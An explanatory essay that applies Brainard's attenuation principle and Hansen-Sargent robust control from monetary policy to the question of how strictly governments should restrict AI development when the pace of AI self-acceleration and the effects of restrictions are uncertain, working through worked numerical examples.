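# Caution or stronger action under uncertainty about AI acceleration: Brainard's attenuation principle and robust control

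## The policymaker's problem and how it maps onto AI acceleration

Brainard's attenuation principle and robust control, both best known from monetary economics, address how doubt should change the strength of a policy. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that, under certain conditions, a policymaker who is unsure what a policy does should do less of it. Robust control is a set of methods, with roots in engineering, for choosing policies that perform acceptably even if the policymaker's model is wrong. Economists who first applied it to interest rates often concluded that the policymaker should do more.

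Governments now face the same question about AI self-acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that such a speed-up could compound. But much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A government can therefore see a speed-up but cannot tell how strong the effect is or how long it will last. It still has to decide whether that uncertainty is a reason to restrict AI development less than it otherwise would, or more.

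Nobody seems to have applied the monetary comparison to this decision in print, and the comparison fits imperfectly in several places.

### Why central banks met the question first

Central banks have to set policy under uncertainty. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, lists the reasons: the current state of the economy is uncertain, its responses to shocks are hard to quantify, new shocks keep arriving, and economists have only imprecise estimates of how the policy instrument affects output and prices.

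In the 1960s many economists thought they could manage all this. In his speech *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, Jefferson (2024), vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, recalls the hope that better econometric models and control methods from engineering would smooth out the business cycle. Milton Friedman objected that monetary policy works with "long and variable lags" and that fine-tuning was hubris. Brainard's paper, from the same years, expressed part of that worry mathematically. Central bankers still discuss the problem. In his speech *Robustness*, Pill (2026), the Bank of England's chief economist, looks for a policy that keeps inflation near 2% across a broad set of possible environments.

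One episode comes close to the AI case. In the mid-1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that new technology had raised the growth rate of productivity. If so, interest rates could stay low without causing inflation. Greenspan (2004) recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that there were signs of the change in orders for high-tech equipment from 1993, but the official figures did not show it clearly until later in the decade. According to Jefferson, Greenspan urged colleagues to wait one more meeting. Inflation fell from above 2% in 1996 to below 2% in the next two years, and the Fed raised its main rate just once. This is only one success, and a central bank that wrongly waits can usually raise rates at the next meeting. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a government that wrongly waits could still correct its mistake.

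### The model

Brainard's problem fits on one line. In the notation of Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009),

y = x − kr

Here y is the variable the policymaker wants to hold at zero, and x is the value y would take if the policymaker did nothing. The policymaker chooses r, the strictness of the policy. The policy effect, k, is how much one unit of strictness lowers y.

Barlevy scores outcomes by y² alone. Using the instrument then costs nothing, and the best policy cancels the disturbance completely by setting r = x/k. Restrictions on AI do cost something, so the loss function, the formula that scores how bad an outcome is, needs a second term:

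loss = y² + λr²

λ (lambda) stands for the loss that strictness causes directly. The loss from missing the target is quadratic, so a miss of two units causes four times as much loss as a miss of one, and a miss below the target causes as much as an equal miss above it.

To find the best r, put the first equation into the second, which gives (x − kr)² + λr². Raising r slightly lowers the first term at the rate 2k(x − kr) and raises the second at the rate 2λr. At the best r these two rates are equal, so k(x − kr) = λr, and therefore

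r = kx / (k² + λ)

This is the certainty response, the strictness that would be best if every unknown quantity equalled its central estimate. When k, x and λ all equal 1, it is 0.5. Half the excess remains (y = 0.5), and the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Doing nothing would give a loss of 1, and so would cancelling the whole excess with r = 1.

The policymaker in this example faces no uncertainty and stops halfway only because strictness has downsides. Attenuation means responding less than the certainty response because of uncertainty, so here it means an r below 0.5. A stronger response means an r above 0.5. Jefferson describes Brainard's procedure as working out the best policy for a world without uncertainty, then adjusting it for the particular uncertainty at hand.

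A larger x always raises r and a larger λ always lowers it, but a larger policy effect k can do either. With x and λ still at 1, r is 0.4 when k is 0.5, rises to 0.5 when k is 1, and falls back to 0.4 when k is 2. This happens because a weak policy achieves too little to justify the drawbacks of heavy use, while a powerful one needs only light use. Evidence that restrictions work better than expected therefore doesn't always justify stricter ones.

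### What the symbols mean for AI

| Symbol | For a central bank | For a government facing AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| y | Inflation above its target | Pace of AI progress beyond what safeguards can handle |
| x | That gap if the bank does nothing | That excess if the government does nothing |
| r | Rise in the interest rate | Strictness of restrictions on AI development |
| k | Fall in inflation per unit of r | Fall in the excess pace per unit of strictness |
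| λ | Direct cost of moving the rate | Benefits of AI lost to the restrictions |

Suppose, for illustration, that safety testing, security and law can keep up with AI progress at its 2025 pace, and that AI now moves twice as fast. Then x equals one year's worth of 2025 progress per year. Evidence of self-acceleration helps us estimate x, but estimating k requires largely separate evidence about what licensing or limits on computing power would achieve.

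The mapping to AI is weakest for y. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, whereas the doubling at Anthropic comes from an internal version of an index of AI capabilities, as Cotra explains. Even a perfect index would not be enough, because the model also requires the pace that safeguards can absorb, which has no agreed measure.

Unlike an interest rate, strictness is also hard to express as a single number, because a duty to report training runs and a ban on the largest ones differ in kind. It is safer to treat r as the strength of one particular instrument, with its own k and λ, than as the overall severity of government policy.

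The quadratic loss fits central banks better than it fits AI, because it treats progress that is slower than safeguards could handle as exactly as bad as progress that is too fast by the same amount. Someone who fears that fast progress could end in an irreversible catastrophe will reject that symmetry, and someone who thinks λ already includes the benefits of AI will object that penalizing a negative y counts them twice. Herbst, Nicolò and colleagues, economists in the Federal Reserve System, find that risk-management considerations become important when risks are asymmetric. The symmetric loss is a useful starting point because it isolates the effect of uncertainty when nothing else is asymmetric.

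The model also covers only one period. If acceleration compounds, this year's y helps determine next year's x, and the model leaves that out.

### What noise in the evidence changes

Now let the government be unsure of x. It has a best estimate, and the truth differs from that estimate by an error that averages zero and has variance σ². The expected loss becomes

(estimate of x − kr)² + σ² + λr²

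The variance enters as a separate term that does not depend on the strictness r, so the best r is the same as before, with the estimate in place of x. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

For example, suppose k and λ are still 1 and x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its average is 1. At r = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 if there was no problem (x = 0) and 2.5 if the problem was large (x = 2), for an average of 1.5. Cutting r to 0.4 or raising it to 0.6 increases the average loss to 1.52. If the two possible values of x are further apart, at −1 and 3, the average loss at r = 0.5 rises to 4.5, but 0.5 is still the best choice.

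The result extends beyond a single decision. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a policymaker who acts in several periods and learns along the way. Under certain conditions, the best first action is the one they would choose if every uncertain element equalled its mean. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the many-period version numerically in a model that, like the one here, puts a quadratic penalty on both missing the target and using the instrument. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the expected loss grows but the decision rule does not change. The policymaker can therefore forecast first and then optimise as though the forecast were certain.

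A wide error band on the evidence for AI acceleration does not by itself justify either restraint or forceful action. "The evidence is too uncertain to justify acting" and "the evidence is so uncertain that we must act" each need a further premise, such as that the policy's effect is uncertain or that erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other, and the conclusion depends on that premise.

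Noise does give the government a reason to find out more. In the example with x at 0 or 2, a government that learned the true value before acting would choose r = 0 or r = 1 accordingly, and its average loss would fall by a third, from 1.5 to 1. That reduction is the value of the information, before accounting for the effort of getting it.

Certainty equivalence comes with a condition that is easy to break in practice: it applies to the best estimate of x, and a raw measurement is usually not the best estimate. Swanson (2000), in *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules*, works through the difference. A policymaker starts with an expectation and gets a noisy reading. The best estimate moves from the expectation towards the reading by the fraction

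variance of x / (variance of x + variance of the noise)

and noisier readings therefore move it less. Say a government expected x to be 1, with a variance of 1, and a new report puts it at 3. If the noise in the report also has a variance of 1, the best estimate is 2 and the certainty response is 1. If the noise has a variance of 3, the estimate is 1.5 and the response drops to 0.75.

The same arithmetic can also justify a stricter policy when a report is noisy. A government that expected x to be 3 and receives a reassuring report of 1 should set r at 1 if the report is fairly good and at 1.25 if it is poor. Noise weakens the response to the report, but whether this makes policy stricter or looser depends on what the government believed beforehand. Swanson also finds that a policymaker who discounts one indicator should give more weight to the others. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Indicator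 Variables for Optimal Policy*, draw the same distinction between the estimate and the raw observation in a model where people's expectations of the future matter. For AI, this means that a government that doubts one developer's internal figures should give more weight to benchmark results and other outside evidence, rather than treat acceleration as zero.

### Missing probabilities, and two meanings of "cautious"

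Certainty equivalence relies on an average over outcomes, which the policymaker can't calculate without probabilities. Greenspan distinguishes risk, where the policymaker knows the probability distribution of outcomes, from "Knightian uncertainty" (after the economist Frank Knight), where the distribution is unknown. In practice, policymakers are never quite sure which one they face, and Greenspan suggests treating the two as ends of a continuum. Barlevy adds that probabilities are hardest to assign to rare events with little historical precedent. AI self-acceleration fits that description rather well.

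For example, if x is either 0 or 2 and the larger value has probability p, the average of x is 2p and the certainty response is p. A government that cannot put a number on p can conclude only that its response should lie somewhere between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (full strictness). Assuming equal odds does not solve the problem, because that is itself an assumption about likelihoods, as Barlevy points out in a similar example.

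The government can still use its best judgement of the odds and minimise the average loss, which is essentially how Greenspan described the Federal Reserve's practice. Or it can use robust control, guarding against the worst case among the models the government is unwilling to rule out. The two approaches are more similar than they sound. Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that a version of the two-step procedure still applies when the decision maker distrusts the model. The optimising step does not change, and the distrust affects only the forecasts.

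Much of the confusion about which approach is prudent comes from the word "cautious". It can mean making a small policy change. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended this kind of caution when he advised central bankers to work out the right response ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". It can also mean guarding against disaster, which may take a large change. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates although it expected the American economy to keep growing satisfactorily. Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, explained the cut as protection against a small chance of severe financial disruption, accepting some extra risk of inflation.

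European central bankers faced a choice between the two meanings of caution in 2022, when inflation surged. In the speech *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, Schnabel (2022), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, contrasted a path of "caution" with one of "determination". She recommended determination because it reduces the risk of very bad outcomes, which makes it the cautious path in the second sense of the word.

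With AI the ambiguity is worse, because both a light reporting rule and a moratorium can be called cautious. Guarding against disaster does not always favour the moratorium, either. If the disaster a government most wants to avoid is strict rules driving development to places where it can neither see nor influence the work, guarding against it means restricting less.

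## Why uncertain policy effects call for a weaker response

Noise in the estimate of x leaves the best policy unchanged because the choice of r doesn't affect the size of the noise. But when a government is uncertain about the policy effect k, using the policy more heavily makes the outcome more uncertain. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed why this calls for a weaker response.

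### The derivation

In Barlevy's notation, the model becomes

y = x − (k + ε)r + u

Here k is the average policy effect, and ε (epsilon) is the difference between the true effect and that average. ε averages zero and has variance σ². From here on, σ² measures uncertainty about the policy's effect rather than about x. Everything else the policymaker cannot foresee goes into u, which also averages zero and, for now, is unrelated to ε. As in Brainard's model, λ is zero to begin with, so strictness carries no direct penalty.

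The policymaker wants the smallest average of y². Once we square the equation and take the average, the terms that contain ε or u only once drop out, and the expected loss is

(x − kr)² + σ²r² + variance of u

A Bank of England article, *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, describes the trade-off as one between bias and variance. The bias is the miss the policymaker expects, x − kr. The part of the variance that the policymaker controls is σ²r², the spread in outcomes that the policy itself creates. Raising r slightly lowers the squared bias at the rate 2k(x − kr) and raises the variance at the rate 2σ²r. At the best r these rates are equal, so

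r = kx / (k² + σ²) = x / (k + σ²/k)

If the policymaker knows the effect exactly, σ² is zero and r is the certainty response, x/k. Any uncertainty about the effect makes r smaller. With k = 1, a variance of 0.25 lowers the response to 0.8x, and a variance of 1 lowers it to 0.5x.

For example, let x be 1 and suppose a unit of strictness is equally likely to lower y by 0 or by 2, so its effect has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. At the certainty response, r = 1, y ends up at 1 if the policy has no effect and at −1 if it is twice as strong as expected. The loss is 1 in both cases, the same as the loss from doing nothing. At r = 0.5, y is either 1 or 0, and the average loss falls to 0.5.

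Slightly weakening the response helps because it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. At r = 1 the expected miss is zero, and the square of a small miss is tiny, so cutting r to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the squared bias while taking 0.19 off the variance. Each further cut adds more squared bias and removes less variance, until the two changes balance at r = 0.5. Barlevy attributes the whole result to the fact that acting makes the outcome more volatile, whereas not acting doesn't. He finds that a worst-case version of the model also calls for a weaker response.

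### How much doubt it takes

The share of the certainty response that survives is k² / (k² + σ²), which depends only on σ/k, the size of the doubt relative to the average effect. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that this ratio is the inverse of the t-statistic, which researchers use to judge whether an estimated effect differs from zero. At a t-statistic of 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, the formula gives 80% of the certainty response.

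At a t-statistic of 1, the evidence is poor. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about one chance in six that the policy does the opposite of what the government intends. Yet under the formula, the best response is still half of what it would be if the effect were certain. It falls to a tenth only when the standard deviation is three times the average effect. So somebody who opposes almost any restriction on AI because its effects are uncertain must either be extremely uncertain or have another argument, such as a high direct cost.

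That cost is easy to put back. With λ restored, the expected loss gains a term λr², and the best response becomes

r = kx / (k² + λ + σ²)

Doubt about the policy effect therefore has the same effect on the response as an increase in the policy's direct cost. When k, x, λ and σ² all equal 1, the response is 0.33, compared with 0.5 when the government is sure of the effect. Doubt cuts the response by a third here, rather than by half as it did without λ, because the direct cost had already reduced the response.

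Ignoring Brainard's attenuation principle adds only a little to the expected loss in this example. A government that stays at 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 0.67 at the best response and 1 if it does nothing. Doing nothing because the effect is uncertain would be a much bigger mistake than failing to attenuate.

### Which policy counts as standing still

The model assumes that the policymaker understands the setting r = 0 best. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019) make this assumption explicit in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*. They measure the interest rate from its normal long-run level, and uncertainty leads their central bank to keep the rate closer to that level because the bank knows that level's effects best.

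Other regulators can use the same set-up. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* (2016), a Bank of England staff paper, replaces the interest rate with the capital that banks must hold. The familiar setting need not be zero. A government might have licensed AI development strictly for years, at r = 1.4, and now learn that the excess pace is smaller than it thought, so that the certainty response is 1. If its doubt grows with the distance from the rules it knows, and k and σ² are both 1, its best choice is 1.2. By Brainard's reasoning, then, this government should loosen its rules less than it would if it were sure of their effect.

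So the principle favours familiar policy. It favours light regulation of AI only where light regulation is the familiar policy, and even there one could object that the familiar rules now apply to an unfamiliar technology. In the model, that objection concerns u, the part of the outcome the government can't foresee whatever it does. Uncertainty about u changes the best response only if u is correlated with the policy's effect.

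### When the policy works best in the worst cases

Brainard himself pointed out that such a connection can reverse the advice. Let c be the covariance between ε and u. A positive c means that the policy tends to be stronger than average when the problem is bigger than expected. The expected loss then contains an extra term, −2cr, and with λ back at zero the best response is

r = (kx + c) / (k² + σ²)

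This is larger than the certainty response x/k whenever c is larger than σ²x/k.

Suppose the excess pace is equally likely to be 2 or 0, and a unit of strictness removes 1.5 in the bad case but only 0.5 in the harmless one. Then x and k are both 1, σ² is 0.25, and c is 0.5, twice the threshold for a stronger response. The best r is 1.2, with an average loss of 0.2, compared with 0.25 at the certainty response of 1 and 0.4 at the basic formula's 0.8. The policy is weak in the harmless case, so being too strict there does little damage and the government can prepare for the bad case.

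If c is positive, the government should act even when its best estimate is that there is no problem. With x set to 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula still gives r = 0.4, as a kind of insurance. But c can also be negative. If strictness removes only 0.5 in the bad case and 1.5 in the harmless one, c is −0.5 and, with x back at 1, the best response drops to 0.4.

Limits on computing power for AI could have their strongest or weakest effect when acceleration is fastest, which is when the government most needs them. The effect would be strongest if self-acceleration depends on running huge numbers of AI researchers on huge numbers of chips, and weakest if it comes from clever ideas that need few chips. Judging which is closer to the truth requires evidence about how restrictions work.

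Sometimes a single unknown affects both the size of the problem and the effect of the policy. Dupraz and colleagues treat the link between demand and inflation as known in their main model, because uncertainty about it would make the disturbance and the policy's effect correlated. For AI, the shared unknown might be how much growth in computing power adds to the excess pace. Suppose computing power is growing by one unit, each unit of strictness cancels one unit of growth, and each unit of growth adds either 0 or 2 to the excess pace, with equal odds. One unit of strictness then brings y to zero in both cases, so there is no reason to weaken the response if strictness has no direct drawbacks.

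With λ = 1, this shared doubt raises the best response to 0.67, above the certainty response of 0.5. The policy effect has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, as in the earlier example where the best response was 0.33. The only difference is that here the policy works only if the problem is real. A government therefore needs to know what a policy's effect depends on, as well as that the effect is uncertain, before concluding that it should hold back.

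### Combining several imperfect instruments

If the government knew every effect exactly and strictness did no direct harm, one instrument would be enough to hit one target. Brainard found that when effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses all the available instruments, even with a single target. An investor buys many different shares for the same reason, so that their bad years don't all coincide.

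Suppose two instruments each have an average effect of 1 and a variance of 1, their errors are unrelated, x is 1 and λ is 0. With only one instrument, the best response is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.5. With both, the government should set each at 0.33, which raises the combined response to 0.67 and lowers the expected loss to 0.33. With nine such instruments, it should set each at 0.1, for a combined response of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.1.

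So the advice to do less applies much more to each instrument than to the policy as a whole. A government that is unsure about the effects of licensing, computing limits and security rules has a reason to use each one sparingly, but that doesn't mean the whole package should be weak.

Adding a second instrument helps even if it is fairly unreliable. If its variance is 4, the best settings are 0.44 for the reliable instrument and 0.11 for the other, and the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.44. This gain depends on the errors being unrelated. If licensing and computing limits would both fail for the same reason, such as developers moving abroad, they are closer to one instrument than to two. With perfectly matched errors, the combined response goes back to 0.5. The calculation also leaves out the money and staff needed to run each additional set of rules.

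### How central bankers use the principle

According to Dupraz and colleagues, Brainard's result became widely known among central bankers in the 1990s through a book by Alan Blinder, whose advice to "do less" became its usual reading. Blinder did not think the mathematics was general. In *Critical Issues for Modern Major Central Bankers*, a talk at a European Central Bank conference in 1999, he reported that his endorsement had prompted a good deal of academic work, surprisingly little of which supported the principle. By then, researchers had found several examples in which uncertain effects, combined with another factor, called for a stronger response. Blinder conceded that the result was "fragile" but added that "my gut still tells me that Brainard was right in practice". He formed that instinct through experience in central banking, where the next meeting is usually a few weeks away.

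The best-known version of this argument comes from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. In his 2018 speech *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, he compared policy to a medicine of unknown potency, which one should start at "a somewhat smaller dose". He added that this is "not a universal truth". He said doing too little is worse than doing too much when the central bank is trying to avert something severe, such as a financial crisis, or when people's expectations of inflation threaten to drift.

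Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, used the idea to defend acting. The bank had just postponed the earliest date for raising interest rates and announced new two-year loans to commercial banks. In Draghi and de Guindos's *Press Conference* (2019), a journalist asks why it did not wait until there was less uncertainty. Draghi answered that uncertainty doesn't mean doing nothing, and that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". He was explaining why the bank had moved at all, though people often quote the line as advice to be timid.

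Neither Powell nor Draghi was mainly worried about uncertain policy effects, which are what Brainard's result covers. Powell's speech is mostly about how hard it is to locate the natural rate of unemployment and similar benchmarks. Draghi was worried about trade disputes, Brexit and emerging markets. Much of that uncertainty concerns the state of the economy, which belongs in x or u. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2024) stress in *A pitfall of cautiousness*, a summary for general readers, that Brainard's argument does not apply to it. People can easily make the same mistake with AI by citing Brainard when they are unsure about the acceleration rather than about what the rules would do.

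A small response is also different from a gradual one. Brainard's model has one period, so it shows how far the policymaker should go but not how fast. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is best. Other arguments for going slowly don't depend on uncertainty. For example, Dupraz and colleagues mention the financial stability argument that sudden changes in interest rates can disrupt banks' profits and balance sheets.

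The principle calls for the most caution with new instruments, because their effects are the least known. Dupraz and colleagues make this point about the unconventional measures that central banks use when they cannot cut interest rates any further. A central bank following the principle is then most reluctant to act when it has no other instruments left. Most of the instruments a government might use to slow AI self-acceleration would also be new.

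### When people expect the caution

In Brainard's model, nobody reacts to what they think the policymaker will do. But expectations affect inflation, because firms that expect higher prices raise their own prices now. Dupraz and colleagues (*International Journal of Central Banking*, 2023) argue that this reaction can defeat the purpose of attenuation.

Their model adds one term to Brainard's. Inflation above target becomes

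y = x − (k + ε)r + e

where e is the amount by which firms expect inflation to exceed the target. The bank treats e as given when it sets the interest rate, so it applies Brainard's formula to x + e instead of x.

With k, x and σ² again equal to 1 and λ at 0, the bank sets r at 0.5 if firms expect inflation on target, and inflation ends up 0.5 too high on average. But firms that know how the bank behaves can predict this, so they expect inflation to be 0.5 too high. The bank then faces a problem of 1.5, sets r at 0.75, and leaves inflation 0.75 too high. Firms can predict that as well. Their forecasts are correct on average only when r reaches 1 and inflation is 1 above target.

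The bank has now raised rates as far as it would have without any uncertainty. It takes on all the variance it was trying to avoid and still misses its target, so its expected loss is 2. If everyone had known that the bank would ignore the uncertainty, it would also have set r at 1, but expectations would have been on target and its expected loss would have been 1.

This happens only with disturbances that firms see coming. When a disturbance surprises them, their expectations are already fixed, and the bank can attenuate its response as Brainard recommends. Dupraz and colleagues also study a version in which firms learn gradually. The bank can then respond weakly at first, but it has to make up the difference later as firms realise what is happening.

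The trouble comes from discretion, under which the bank decides case by case and ignores how its own habits affect expectations. A bank that could commit in advance would respond fully to foreseen disturbances and still hold back on surprises. In the model, its interest rates would be the same as under discretion, but foreseen disturbances would no longer push inflation off target. If a bank can't commit, society can appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. Such a banker will overreact to surprises, so the best choice depends on how many disturbances people foresee. If they foresee all of them, the ideal appointee ignores the uncertainty altogether.

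It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Dupraz and colleagues say in their summary that the model is too stylised to estimate how much worse outcomes are when policymakers follow Brainard. The model also assumes that expected inflation feeds one for one into actual inflation. If only half of it fed through, the same arithmetic would give r = 0.67 under discretion and r = 0.8 under the best commitment. Both are stronger than Brainard's 0.5 but weaker than the certainty response of 1, so partial feedback weakens the case for attenuation without removing it.

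### Whether AI developers would react in the same way

The argument carries over only if developers push ahead faster when they expect a weak government response. A race between developers could have this effect, because a company has more reason to hurry if it expects its rivals to carry on unhindered, much as a shop has more reason to raise its prices if it expects its competitors to raise theirs. A company may also order data centres years ahead if it assumes nobody will stop it from using them.

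But expectations could also have the opposite effect. A developer who expects strict limits next year may rush its largest training runs through this year. In that case, an expected weak response would slow development, and the pitfall would disappear or even reverse. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the instrument. Developers have less to gain from rushing if a limit also applies to models already trained.

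The model also requires the private side to see the disturbance coming, and AI fits this requirement better than inflation does. Developers see their own research speed up, while a government depends largely on what they disclose, so a speed-up that surprises the government may not surprise the companies causing it. This gap also makes it harder for the government to respond than for the central bank in the model, which can see the disturbance by the time it sets the interest rate.

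Commitment would mean a law or agreement that sets in advance how strict the rules become at each measured pace of AI progress. The government would need a measure that developers can't easily game or withhold. Developers would also have to believe that a later government would impose the restrictions even when faced with the actual losses they cause.

Central banks took a long time to earn that kind of belief. Powell says they learned to anchor expectations from the high inflation of the 1960s and 1970s, and argues that anchored expectations helped make Alan Greenspan's waiting in the 1990s fairly safe. People trusted that inflation would come back down, so a late response would have done less harm. A government with no record of restraining AI developers lacks that trust, and if it waits, developers may reasonably conclude that it will keep waiting.

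## How robust control plans against the worst plausible model

Brainard's formula requires an estimate of σ², the variance of the policy's effect, but a government that has never restrained AI developers has little to base one on. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for decisions in which nobody can supply the probabilities. The rule, which economists call minimax, is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

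*Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) explains robust control with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile into a dense forest, at right angles to a long straight road, takes a nap and wakes up not knowing which way the road lies. The hiker could walk a mile in any direction and then follow the circle of one-mile radius around the napping place, which takes about 7.28 miles in the worst case. In 1957 Isbell found a path that reaches the road within about 6.40 miles wherever it lies, the shortest distance any path can guarantee. The hiker can choose this path without estimating where the road probably is.

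Minimax works the same way in the earlier example where x is either 0 or 2, k and λ are both 1, and the government can't say how likely each value is. The minimax response is r = 1, which gives a loss of 2 whichever value is true. A weaker response would give a loss above 2 if x is 2, and a stronger one would do so if x is 0. At even odds, the response with the smallest average loss was r = 0.5, so planning for the worst case makes the response twice as strict.

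Unlike the hiker, who knows every place the road could be, a government has no complete list of the values x could take, and the minimax answer depends heavily on the largest value it includes. If the largest value it can't rule out is x = 4, minimax gives r = 2, and if it is x = 10, minimax gives r = 5. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) criticizes Wald's rule for treating every situation with extreme pessimism, whatever the evidence about which values are plausible. Robust control still uses Wald's rule, but applies it to a shorter list of values.

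### A best guess and its neighbours

In the mid-1970s, control engineers found that some policies they had designed on the assumption that a model was correct performed much worse than they should have. They responded by developing ways to design policies that work well across a set of models close to a basic one, as Hansen and Sargent (2001) recount in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*. In *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, Giordani and Söderlind (2004) give the example of a rocket. It is better to program it to get very close to its target even if the equations of motion are off than to hit the target exactly if they are right but otherwise go completely astray.

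Hansen and Sargent brought these methods to economics. Their policymaker starts from the best single model available, called the approximating model, but suspects that it is somewhat wrong. The model contains random shocks that average zero. A distortion shifts that average, and the shift may depend on the current and past state of the economy. Giordani and Söderlind point out that such shifts can represent wrong coefficients, shocks that last longer than the model allows, and curved relationships that the model treats as straight lines. This setup makes sense only because the shocks are random, since without noise an error would show up in the data at once.

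Relative entropy measures the size of a distortion. It is the average, over outcomes generated by the distorted model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under that model and its probability under the approximating model. It is zero if the two models agree. If the distortion shifts the mean of a normally distributed shock with variance s² by w, the relative entropy is w²/(2s²). Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the entropy, and the same shift produces less entropy when the data are noisier.

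To find a robust policy, the policymaker imagines an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the most harmful distortion of the model. The policymaker can either limit the distortion's entropy or allow any distortion but impose a penalty of θ (theta) per unit of entropy. Each limit corresponds to one value of θ, and a looser limit corresponds to a lower θ. If θ is infinite, the opponent never distorts the model and the policymaker plans in the ordinary way. A lower θ means the policymaker is more afraid of error.

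Hansen and Sargent stress that the opponent is fictitious, a device for computing the policy. Using it doesn't require believing that nature, or an AI company, is trying to do as much harm as possible.

### A small illustration

The one-line model from the first section is enough to show how this changes a policy. The following example is only an illustration, and much simpler than the models Hansen and Sargent use. The opponent adds w to the target variable:

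y = x − kr + w

The opponent pays θw², with θ greater than 1, and tries to make the following as large as possible:

(x − kr + w)² + λr² − θw²

The miss that the government expects is x − kr. Raising w slightly raises the first term at the rate 2(x − kr + w) and the opponent's payment at the rate 2θw. These are equal when

w = (x − kr) / (θ − 1)

so the opponent makes the expected miss worse, in proportion to its size. Putting this w back into the expression turns the squared miss, (x − kr)², into

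(x − kr)² × θ/(θ − 1)

The government now minimises this plus λr², and its best response is

r = kx / (k² + λ(θ − 1)/θ)

If θ were 1 or less, the opponent could gain without limit by making w ever larger, and no policy would offer any protection.

With k, x and λ all equal to 1, the response is 0.5 under certainty and 0.67 at θ = 2. At θ = 2 the factor θ/(θ − 1) is also 2, so the government acts as though missing the target mattered twice as much as before, while the downsides of strictness matter the same amount. Those downsides made it stop halfway under certainty, and they now weigh less in comparison.

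| θ | Error the government guards against (w) | Best response (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear of error) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The response never goes above 1, the strictness that would cancel the whole estimated excess.

A government that did not fear error but estimated the excess at 1.33 instead of 1 would also choose 0.67. Robust control here amounts to making a deliberately pessimistic forecast and responding to it normally, as in the Hansen and Sargent result from the first section.

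If the approximating model is right, the stricter response gives a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.5 at the certainty response. If the excess is a third higher than the model implies, its loss is 0.89, compared with 0.94. The stricter response is better whenever the excess is more than a sixth higher than the model implies. If the excess is a third lower, the stricter response is considerably worse, with a loss of 0.44 compared with 0.28. The opponent never chooses that error, because it would bring y closer to zero.

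Robust control also guarantees the government a limit on its loss. At θ = 2, the loss can't exceed 0.67 + 2w², whatever w turns out to be. At θ = 4, the limit is 0.57 + 4w², which is lower if the model is nearly right and higher if it is far off. The choice of θ therefore sets how quickly the limit rises as the model gets worse. Hansen and Sargent derive the same kind of bound for their general model.

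Fear of this kind of error strengthens the response only when the penalty on acting would otherwise weaken it. If λ is zero, the government already cancels the whole estimated excess by setting r = x/k, so the expected miss is zero. Adding w to that miss would raise the loss by w², but the opponent would incur a larger penalty, θw², so the opponent does nothing and the response stays the same.

Noise in the evidence did not affect the best response in the first section, but it matters here because it makes errors in the model harder to detect. If the penalty per unit of entropy stays fixed, θ is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise. Doubling the variance could, for example, lower θ from 4 to 2, which would raise the response from 0.57 to 0.67. Giordani and Söderlind explain that the opponent does the most damage for a given budget where forecast errors are largest. Someone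 who argues that AI policy should be stricter because the evidence is noisy needs a premise like this, that the noise may be hiding an error in the model.

### How much error to fear

The analysis so far does not determine θ, and a government could justify almost any strictness between 0.5 and 1 by adjusting it. Hansen and Sargent propose choosing θ so that the policy guards only against models that are hard to distinguish from the approximating model using the available data.

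They measure this with a detection-error probability. For a given value of θ, they work out the corresponding worst-case model. They then generate many artificial samples, each as long as the real data, half from the approximating model and half from the worst-case model. For each sample, they pick whichever model fits better. The detection-error probability is the share of wrong picks. It is 50% when the two models are identical, and it falls as lower values of θ make them differ more. According to Giordani and Söderlind, Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ so that the probability is between 10% and 20%.

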